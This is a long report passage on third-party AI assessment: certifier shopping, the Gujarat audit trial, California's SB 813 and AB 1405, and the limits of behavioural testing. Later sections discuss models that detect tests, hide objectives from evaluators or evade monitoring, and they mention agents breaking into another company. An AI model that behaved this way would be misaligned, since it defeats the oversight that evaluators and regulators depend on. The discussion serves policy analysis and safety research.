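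Frequent reassessment can partly replace withdrawing certificates. KT had to get a new CAT certificate for its new language model because the old one didn't cover it. Suppose a developer releases a model every year and the assessor wrongly passes 20% of the models that don't meet the criteria. A developer that has stopped meeting the criteria then has an 80% chance of being refused a certificate at its next release, so it is better off continuing to meet them even if that costs up to 88% of the premium. The government then only needs to refuse a powerful company a new certificate, rather than withdraw an existing one.

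## Who chooses, pays and vouches for the assessor

Regular reassessment ensures that holders still meet the criteria only if the assessor is willing to refuse those that don't. In Dubai and Korea, the scheme owner does the checking. Many other plans for AI leave it to private firms, and each developer would choose and pay its own assessor. Assessors can then apply strict criteria loosely, because one that refuses too many applicants loses them to a rival.

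### Shopping for a friendly assessor

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole study a sponsor who needs an outsider's endorsement to win over users, such as a company promoting a technical standard or a firm selling bonds. Certifiers differ in how they weigh the sponsor's interests against the users'. The sponsor picks the friendliest certifier whose endorsement will still persuade users. A sponsor with an attractive product can therefore go to a lenient certifier, while one with a doubtful product needs a strict certifier and may also have to offer users better terms.

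Suppose that hospital chatbots score anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and that a hospital buys only if it expects a score of at least 60. Three assessors each offer a mark, requiring a score of 20, 50 or 80. The developer doesn't yet know how its chatbot will score. Chatbots with the easiest mark average 60, so the hospital will buy them. The developer has an 80% chance of getting that mark and no reason to try for the others. If the developer is famous and the hospital adds 10 points to the score it expects, the developer needs no mark. If the developer is unknown and the hospital takes off 15 points, the easiest mark is no longer enough, and the developer tries for the one that requires 50. The assessor that requires 80 gets no clients in any of these cases, although it would tell the hospital most about any one chatbot.

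Buyers limit the damage in this model because they know how lenient each certifier is and ignore any that is too lenient. That protection disappears when several assessors award the same mark. Suppose the government writes one set of criteria that 30 of every 100 chatbots meet, and lets applicants choose between two assessors. The careful one wrongly passes 5% of the chatbots that fall short, and the careless one passes 20%. Developers who suspect that their chatbots fall short go to the careless assessor, which passes 14 of the 70. As in the earlier example, about 66% of holders then deserve the mark. If everyone had gone to the careful assessor, the figure would have been 89% under the same criteria.

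A developer can reward a friendly assessor by hiring it again, without offering a bribe or a bonus for a good result. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, quoted AI evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

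Assessors can depend on developers for computing power as well as fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that OpenAI provided the computing credits the inquiry used, worth about $400,000. That doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but an investigator that can't afford to run a model without the developer's help would struggle to investigate a developer that refused.

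### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best test of what happens when firms choose their own auditors comes from factory pollution in India. In the state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

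- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random fifth of the readings and measured again.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. American refrigerator makers also clustered at a threshold, but their refrigerators really met it, while the clustering in Gujarat appeared only in the auditors' reports.

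A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Of every 100 plants, 41 met it and 59 did not. Auditors reported seven as over the limit and gave the other 93 clean reports. If those seven really were over it, only 41 of the 93 clean reports (44%) were true. A regulator who knew only how common violations were would have put a plant's chance of meeting the limit at 41%.

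Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. If the same reduction applied to the 52 false reports in the example, about ten would remain, and 80% of clean reports would be true. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

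The trial changed everything at once, so it doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most. Its setting also differs from a voluntary AI certificate in two ways. First, the audits were compulsory and a plant with a bad report risked punishment, while an AI developer with a bad report may only lose a sale. Second, a technician can check an auditor's figure by putting a probe in the chimney, but two competent AI testers might use different questions and honestly disagree about the same chatbot. Still, the temptation to report falsely is much the same in both settings, and the false reports came from licensed professionals applying precise limits.

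### Paying assessors to be thorough

Once a government takes over the payments, it has to decide what to pay for. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models this choice for AI. It studies "regulatory markets", a proposal in which the government sets safety goals and AI companies buy services from private regulators to show that they have met them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever behaviour has earned the most.

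In the model, rewarding private regulators for each unsafe company they catch can fail because some companies take care only when their assessor is good enough to catch them. Suppose a thorough check costs the assessor $20,000 more than a superficial one, and the government pays $100,000 for each catch. A thorough assessor catches none of these companies because they take care when it checks them. A superficial assessor also catches none, because it misses their carelessness, but it spends $20,000 less. Assessors therefore drift towards superficial checks, and companies become more careless.

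Bova and colleagues recommend paying assessors every time, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of $30,000, the thorough assessor keeps $10,000 after its extra costs. The superficial one keeps the full $30,000 unless the government discovers its mistake, in which case it gets nothing. Being thorough is more profitable only if the government discovers more than two-thirds of such mistakes. These amounts are invented, but they show that the recommendation depends on somebody checking the assessors' work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. The model has no data from real AI assessors, of which there are still few.

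### California's SB 813

California spent more than a year deciding how far the state should vouch for private assessors. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI systems, but under the final law the state vouches only for those who assess them. Fathom, which promotes this kind of private oversight, sponsored the bill throughout.

| Version | Who sets the criteria for AI systems | What the assessor provides | Effect in court |
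|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Private bodies designated by the state | A certificate | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Independent verification organizations (IVOs), under plans a commission reviews | A certificate the IVO can withdraw | None listed |
| June 2026 | A state commission, at two levels | An assessment against a state standard | None at first; a July amendment made an audit relevant |
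| Law of September 2026 | No state body; each IVO proposes its methods | An audit | Relevant but not conclusive |

#### A certificate with legal protection

Under the 2025 bill, if someone had sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, the only thing that keeps a sponsor from choosing a lax certifier is that the endorsement is worth nothing unless users believe the certifier. Protection in court would have weakened that constraint, because a developer could have got it through any certifier the state had designated, even one no hospital had heard of. The state could have removed a lax certifier, but until it did, that certifier's clients would have had the same protection as other certifiers' clients.

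#### A certificate without it

By January 2026 the main provisions no longer contained the presumption, although a cost estimate in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still referred to it. The new text would create a commission to designate IVOs. Each IVO would certify AI models and applications "that meet the requirements prescribed by the IVO" and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting them.

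The assessor would thus have written the criteria and checked whether developers met them. The commission would have had to judge whether an IVO's plan would reduce risk to an acceptable level, but above that minimum a developer could have chosen the IVO with the easiest requirements. Buyers would therefore have needed to know how strict each IVO was. Fathom argued that IVOs, unlike fixed regulations, could adapt their oversight as the technology changed, and gave the private green-building scheme LEED as a successful example. TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the framework lacked clear incentives and sufficient safeguards. Other opponents included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

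#### Two levels of standard

The June 2026 text made the state responsible for writing the criteria. A seven-member commission, including people from business, academia and labour, would write two kinds of standard, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A *minimum compliance standard* would set out what a system needs to comply with California law. An *advanced safety standard* would identify systems that substantially exceed that minimum and achieve "demonstrable outcomes". IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard.

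This version would have told buyers the most. The commission would have had to publish each standard with its dates of adoption and latest revision, so a hospital could have seen which version a chatbot had met. Every IVO would have applied the same published criteria, so a developer shopping among IVOs could have affected only how rigorously it was checked. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill partly because the advanced level gave developers who exceeded the minimum "a credible way to show it".

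The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists and take years to agree. TechNet warned that a Californian definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules. The committee's July amendments required the commission to review the standards "regularly" instead of every year, so that it would not spend all its time on reviews. Safety tests can go out of date within months, so this change could have left the advanced standard outdated.

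#### The law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed version no longer included the commission, the two levels or the certificates. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as IVOs. Applicants must show that they have competent staff and can manage conflicts of interest, and must submit the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons that include misleading reports, impaired independence and lapses in cybersecurity.

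The company under assessment may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable result, but the one that Bauer-Kahan described remains, since an IVO with a reputation for harsh reports may not get a second contract. The law includes none of the four changes in the Gujarat trial. The developer chooses the IVO and pays it, nobody has to repeat a sample of the tests, and no payment depends on accuracy.

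No company has to hire an IVO. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing criteria does not mean it recommends or endorses any AI system. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the exact meaning of this rule as unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in the company's favour. If an audit found a fault and the company ignored it, the audit could presumably help the person suing.

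### The registry in AB 1405

Newsom signed Bauer-Kahan's companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Designation as an IVO is an optional credential above registration.

To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, its qualifications and its standard procedure. These are the auditor's own claims, whereas an IVO has to satisfy the agency's criteria. Registered auditors must also show their registration number in their advertising, and a hospital could easily take a state registration number for a sign of quality.

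AB 1405 also regulates the auditor's independence. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. The law also bars any financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. This can't include the audit fee, or there would be no audits, so the fee remains as the most common conflict of interest.

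The governor then brought some deadlines forward in an executive order of 18 September 2026. SB 813 had given the agency until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the order moved that to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry. In December 2026, California still had no criteria for designating IVOs.

### What a buyer can infer from an IVO's report

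Suppose that in 2028 a chatbot seller tells a hospital that an IVO has audited its product. If the IVO is on the agency's list, the hospital can infer that the state found it competent and had not suspended it. The hospital can also infer that the IVO's fee did not depend on the result, unless the IVO broke the law. It can't infer that the chatbot passed anything, because SB 813 sets no threshold and creates no certificate for AI systems.

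The hospital needs the audit report itself, which contains far more than a seal could show. Under AB 1405, the report on a covered audit must set out the audit's scope, results, supporting documentation and limitations, along with remedies for any faults and whether the company followed its own safety standards. But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a seller can keep a bad one private. The annual reports that IVOs send to the agency and the legislature cover the IVOs' own methods, governance and funding, not the systems they audited.

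The scope section matters most. A covered audit of the chatbot firm could check only whether the firm keeps the records that state law requires, which would not tell the hospital how often the chatbot fails to hand an emergency over to a nurse. An IVO may be able to test that, since the agency must consider whether the IVO can assess the risks of a system "in operation". Whether it did so depends on what the seller ordered.

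Two reports may also be hard to compare, because the January and September versions of the bill both let IVOs propose their own methods. One IVO might test 100 emergency conversations and another 1,000 harder ones, and a chatbot that missed one in the first test could be worse than one that missed 30 in the second. The June version would have given the hospital one standard for both.

The hospital could recover some of this by asking the seller a few more questions:

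- Did another auditor examine the chatbot before this one, and may the hospital see that report too?
- Which version of the chatbot did the IVO test, and has the seller changed it since?
- How much of the IVO's income comes from this seller?

SB 813 doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO whose draft it dislikes. It also lets companies reuse audits they commissioned for similar requirements, which, according to Mondaq, could include work done for ISO/IEC 42001. This saves money, but a hospital might then read a relabeled two-year-old assessment of the firm's management.

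### California reconsiders

The governor's executive order also asked the agency to consult experts on stricter rules. The resulting report, published in November 2026, recommends replacing the voluntary approach with baseline standards set by the state and mandatory independent testing during the training, development and deployment of powerful models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who helped to develop the idea of regulatory markets that Bova and colleagues modelled.

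The report suggests that the state consider assigning assessors to developers, as the Gujarat researchers did. It would also have the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that, under the proposals, licensed IVOs would also give regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators would then know much more than they do now, but a hospital would benefit only if the state published something from those findings.

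None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, so for now California has the voluntary law. Members could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

Other proposals would change who pays. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool for evaluators, and the AI company Anthropic has endorsed the idea too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that September asking developers to give evaluators full editorial control and the same access as the developers' own safety staff. They also suggested using several evaluators at once. If one is lenient, the others' findings can expose it, which could provide some of the same check as Gujarat's repeat measurements.

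### Other governments' routes

The main alternatives differ in what the government vouches for. In its 2025 roadmap, the British technology ministry compared three ways to improve the quality of outside checks on AI: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to start with professionals because accreditors need settled standards to judge firms against, and AI assurance had too few. A scheme for professionals can begin with ethics and skills and add technical requirements later. The ministry planned a consortium to draw up a code of ethics and a skills framework, and an £11 million fund for new methods of checking AI.

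Under the British approach, a hospital could learn that the person who tested its chatbot had suitable training, but would learn nothing about the employer's conflicts of interest. A qualified tester whose firm depends on one large client may be under the same pressure as an unqualified one. The roadmap also notes that assessors often can't get the information they need about AI systems, and a professional qualification doesn't give them access to a developer's files.

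Singapore has turned to accrediting AI testers. In 2025 the government's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist firms, which tested products in real use. In other fields, a laboratory's accreditation normally covers named tests, and the laboratory can't claim the accreditor's backing for any others. If AI accreditation works the same way, a hospital could check whether a tester's accreditation covers "handing emergencies over to a nurse". This would be more useful than a general credential, but it requires agreement on how to run the test, which the British ministry thought was missing.

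Connecticut's approach is more tentative. TechNet's objection to SB 813 listed a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5, along with an IVO proposal in Ohio. A pilot could show, for example, whether two IVOs reach the same conclusion about the same chatbot, which California's final law may leave unanswered. The June version of SB 813 would have allowed pilots of its standards, but the final law does not provide for them.

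New York, by contrast, does its own AI testing. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme at a research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists. Developers don't choose or pay the testers. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine a model before release.

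That same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators it had chosen, including METR, and offered them source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These evaluators have more access than New York's testers but less independence, because OpenAI chose them and negotiated the terms. A state could provide both access and independence by assigning assessors and requiring developers to admit them.

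At the federal level, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would require audits twice a year and have a federal centre license the IVOs. The centre would receive the results, refer problems to the Attorney General and publish only aggregate summaries, so buyers would learn about the industry but not about individual developers. Obernolte also supports the FRONTIER Act, which would write testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September.

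At the end of 2026, the federal route to licensed assessors was still a proposal. A bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to be reintroduced. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but that overriding a presidential veto would be much harder.

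### Should a government vouch for assessors or for systems?

One argument for recognising assessors is speed. A government that certifies systems itself has to write criteria for each use and rewrite them as attackers and products change, which took the EU years even for appliances. If it recognises assessors instead, it can leave the tests to specialists, who can change them in a week. It also has fewer things to examine. An agency with 30 staff might get to know ten IVOs well, but hardly 1,000 chatbots.

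Recognising assessors is also more honest than certifying products when nobody knows where to set the threshold. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, notes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. A government seal on a chatbot would hide that difficulty. A good report can explain which tests the assessor ran and how far to trust them.

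These advantages go mostly to readers who can use a report. A large hospital group can pay someone to read 80 pages on a chatbot, but a village clinic can't, and would get more from a mark with a published threshold. Recognising assessors also means the buyer has to trust that the assessor did the work well, because a competent assessor can still do a poor job. In Gujarat the auditors were qualified and the criteria were exact, but most of the plants that broke the limit still got clean reports.

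Papakonstantinou and colleagues object instead that when rules reward only compliance, the legal minimum becomes the most that firms will do, and that firms need a way to prove they have done better. The advanced standard in the June version of SB 813 would have given them one. Under the law as signed, a developer that far exceeds the minimum can order a more thorough audit, but California gives it no mark that a buyer would recognise. Papakonstantinou and colleagues work with an organisation that favours independent certification, so their preference for a mark is unsurprising, but the June text shows that legislators saw the same gap.

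The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that recognition could do more for AI companies than for the public if the system is badly designed. A company that hired the friendliest IVO could cite the audit in court and in its advertising, while the state's disclaimer was on a website few customers would visit.

The case against recognising assessors would be weaker if governments tested the assessors' work as well as their credentials. Suppose an IVO writes 40 reports a year and four of them wrongly clear a faulty system. If the state independently repeats the tests behind 10% of reports, chosen at random, it has about a one in three chance of catching at least one of the four. If it repeats 20%, as in Gujarat, the chance is about 60%. Publishing how often repeat tests confirmed each IVO's findings would also help hospitals judge which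 assessors to trust, and would give developers with good products a reason to choose a strict one. SB 813 lets the agency end an IVO's designation for "conduct that reasonably calls into question" its competence, but without repeat tests the agency would probably learn of such conduct only after a complaint or an accident.

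## What an AI safety test can support

Repeating an assessor's tests would expose careless work, but not a flaw in the tests themselves. Two honest assessors could run the same test on a chatbot, get the same score and both miss a fault that later harms a patient. How much a test can support depends on whether the criteria cover how a firm manages risk, how its system behaves, how well the safeguards hold, or what has happened to people who used the product.

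### Process, behaviour, safeguards and outcomes

A process criterion concerns what a firm does. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard to set such criteria for managing AI. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI, study the impact of any system that could seriously affect people, and evaluate and improve its own performance. It also selects controls from a list in an annex. The organisation can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so a hospital should ask whether the certificate covers the people who built its chatbot.

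Certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The standard leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. In principle, one firm could tolerate one missed emergency in 1,000 and another could tolerate 50, and both could earn the certificate by recording the decision and acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats the certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process, not proof that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, includes the same warning.

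ISO/IEC 42006 also has procedures for special audits and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. A good process, such as investigating every failure, may also find problems that no tester thought of.

A behavioural criterion covers what a system does when tested, such as handing over 99 of 100 test emergencies to a person. Much of this testing examines the underlying language model, but the firm that sells a chatbot adds its own instructions, data and filters. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives this gap as the reason for Singapore's pilot, in which 16 specialist firms tested 17 finished applications. Only five served people outside the organisation, and 12 kept a person involved, so the pilot is a limited guide to a chatbot that answers patients without human involvement.

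A safeguard criterion concerns how hard it is to make the system do harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities. They would let auditors switch the filters on and off. Testing with the filters on shows how well they work, and testing with them off shows how much harm the system could do if they failed. A hospital would want both results, since a chatbot that depends on a single filter could still score well with that filter on.

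An outcome criterion is based on a product's record in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores, from outcomes, meaning the effects on people over time. A chatbot might pass 99 of 100 test emergencies to a nurse but, in use, send nurses so many false alarms that real patients wait 40 minutes. Only the hospital's records would show those delays. A scheme owner would have to decide how much to rely on such records, much as eBay had to choose between measuring sellers' conduct and buyers' reports. A new product has no such records.

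Aviation collects such records through compulsory accident reports, and medicine does so by monitoring drugs after sale. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures in the United States. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has moved the deadline for many of those systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

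### Three new assessments from one body

The British Standards Institution announced three AI assessments on 14 October 2026, in addition to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The table draws on Biometric Update's account of the assessments.

| Assessment | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | A certificate |
| AI risk management | How the developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and the Mark of Trust |
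| Language model performance | How a finished application answers, including correctness and toxicity | An evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data | For now, preparation for a formal assessment under EU law |

The risk-management assessment follows two published frameworks, NIST's and ISO/IEC 23894. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers testing against "clearly defined, measurable criteria", but the buyer still has to decide whether the results are good enough. The hospital could easily prefer a chatbot with a mark to one with a low error rate.

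The biometric assessment covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. A Dutch accreditor gave BSI temporary accreditation for this work in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). But BSI was still waiting to be designated a "notified body", the status an assessor needs to issue formal certificates under the AI Act. A firm that has been through the pilot has had useful practice, but it can't yet claim a legal result.

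Some BSI marks are based on measurement. Before the October launch, BSI gave a mark to Corsight, a maker of facial recognition software, after testing the software on controlled data, checking it for bias and assessing how well it handled poor-quality data. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* notes that the company holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification separately. A buyer who sees a BSI mark therefore needs to find out which assessment it came from.

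International rules for designing such schemes are still at the draft stage. DIN's listing for a proposed framework, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), invited public comments until 3 November 2026.

### When a stricter criterion adds nothing

Suppose a scheme requires that a chatbot miss no more than one emergency in 1,000, and the assessor checks this with 100 test conversations and allows no misses. If the scheme owner then tightens the limit to one in 10,000 but keeps the same test, the same chatbots will pass, so a hospital learns nothing more from the certificate.

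A test of 100 conversations is too small to show that a chatbot meets the original limit of one missed emergency in 1,000. A chatbot that misses one in 100, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of getting through the test without a miss. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 conversations without a miss. For one in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000.

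Those figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. If testers write in complete English sentences and patients type half-sentences, a test of 30,000 conversations will give a very precise result for the wrong kind of message. The scheme owner would gain more by collecting a few hundred realistic messages than by lowering the limit again.

Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that more capable systems are getting better at detecting tests, and that METR considers pre-release capability tests insufficient on their own. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, raising the pass mark from 95% to 99% only requires it to behave better during tests.

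Results also depend on the tester's effort. Suppose skilled attackers need 20 hours on average to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot, with the same spread of times as in the earlier example. A tester who stops after two hours has a 90% chance of finding nothing, while one who continues for 40 hours has a 14% chance. If both found nothing, both could truthfully write "we found no way past the safeguards". A safeguard criterion therefore has to specify the tester's hours, skills and access. Otherwise, an assessor could make a weak product look strong by stopping early.

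### The argument that behavioural tests cannot carry the claims

Better tests would reduce many of these problems. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims cannot be verified by any behavioural test, however good.

The paper's premise is that governments now ask for evidence that a model lacks hidden objectives, early signs of a loss of human control, and the capability to cause a catastrophe. It lists 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The premise is disputable because the paper checks only four of the 21 against the primary legal texts and, by its own account, a company may satisfy a law with documents alone. A voluntary certificate can also avoid the difficulty of showing what a model lacks by claiming less.

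They also argue that outsiders lack the access needed to check such claims. For each law or framework, they compare the access that its evidence assumes with the access that testers such as METR routinely get. The two do not fully match for any of the seven they examine most closely. Singapore's AI Verify comes nearest, because testers can check many of its claims from outside. SB 53 does badly because it requires claims about catastrophic risk but leaves out the third-party checks that were in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

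Seth and Sankarapu argue that the main difficulty would remain even if governments secured better access, and that today's voluntary access mostly gives testers more behaviour to look at. A model that hides an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model without that objective, so assessors can't tell from the record which of the two they tested.

Those who think partial evidence is enough reply that regulators rarely get certainty. Aircraft and medical devices go on sale based on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Passing tests lowers the probability of a fault. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and each test has a 10% chance of revealing one if it exists. After ten clean tests, the chance that the model has a hidden objective drops to under 2%. On this view, that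 reduction is useful even though it isn't proof.

The disagreement is about the "one test out of ten" figure. If a model recognises every test, it never gives itself away, and the estimate stays at 5% after ten tests or 10,000. Nobody knows the true figure, because testers learn only about the models they catch. Seth and Sankarapu add that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI systems fail, so the comparison with aviation makes AI look better than it should. They would revise their position if, over two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release from models' behaviour alone.

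They propose examining the model's internal activity, partly with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read that activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Their proposed voluntary trial would combine probes with two other methods. One alters parts of the model's internal activity to see which parts produce a behaviour, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the minimum scores, and the verifier would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the developer's evidence.

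Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that this would replace one kind of weak evidence with another, since a probe can give consistent readings and still track the wrong thing. They answer that agreement between three methods is harder to get by accident, and that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. They think the early parts of the trial are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which would include KT's, but not yet for the largest models.

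Others would instead limit what a system can do, whatever its objectives. A hospital might let its chatbot answer questions but have a nurse approve any advice about medicines. An assessor can check that the nurse's approval is really required without knowing anything about the model's objectives. Seth and Sankarapu regard this approach as complementary to theirs.

The dispute doesn't affect the hospital's most pressing question, which is how often the chatbot misses emergencies. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, measurable claims, and a rate of missed emergencies is one of those. A certificate that a chatbot handed over 99 of 100 test emergencies could therefore be well founded, but no test an outside assessor can now run would support a certificate that it has no hidden objectives.

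### What an update does to a certificate

Suppose the chatbot firm passes its test in January and connects the chatbot to the hospital's booking system in March. The chatbot now gives a patient with chest pain an appointment for Thursday instead of sending them to a nurse. The language model is the same one the assessor tested, but the certificate no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. They warn that a new tool, a looser filter, different instructions or a different rule for choosing between models can each change the risk, and that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

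If a chatbot firm rents its language model from another company, the supplier can replace the model without the firm changing anything, and the firm may not know.

A fixed validity period is easy to administer, but how much it protects buyers depends on how often the product changes. If a chatbot gets one substantial update a month, and each update has a 5% chance of pushing it below the threshold, 74% of such chatbots would still qualify after six months and 54% after a year.

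Requiring renewal when the product changes ties retesting to actual changes, but it costs more and the developer can manipulate it. A firm that releases four versions a year, at $300,000 per assessment, would pay $1.2 million instead of $300,000. It would have reason to describe a large change as a small one, or to split it into several. A strict trigger can also make products less safe, because a firm that loses its certificate whenever it alters the chatbot may put off repairing a fault. To reduce this risk, a scheme owner could allow urgent repairs immediately and require a retest within, say, 30 days.

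Brundage and colleagues would audit things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents when they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that can change at any time, such as how the system responds to users. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one changed materially, the scheme would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. They acknowledge that experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

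A certificate that covers only one version of a model, like KT's, can stay valid even after a bank using the model rewrites the model's instructions or gives it new tools. A trigger also can't detect changes outside the product, such as a new method of attack or a different group of patients. A sensible scheme would probably combine reviews after major changes with a short maximum term, in case nothing triggers a review.

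### Assurance levels

A certificate usually states a threshold but not how thoroughly anyone checked that it was met. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that thoroughness separately. In this report's terms, the threshold sets the stringency and the level describes the rigour. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

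| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled testing, and any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to the system | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
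| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and extensive monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

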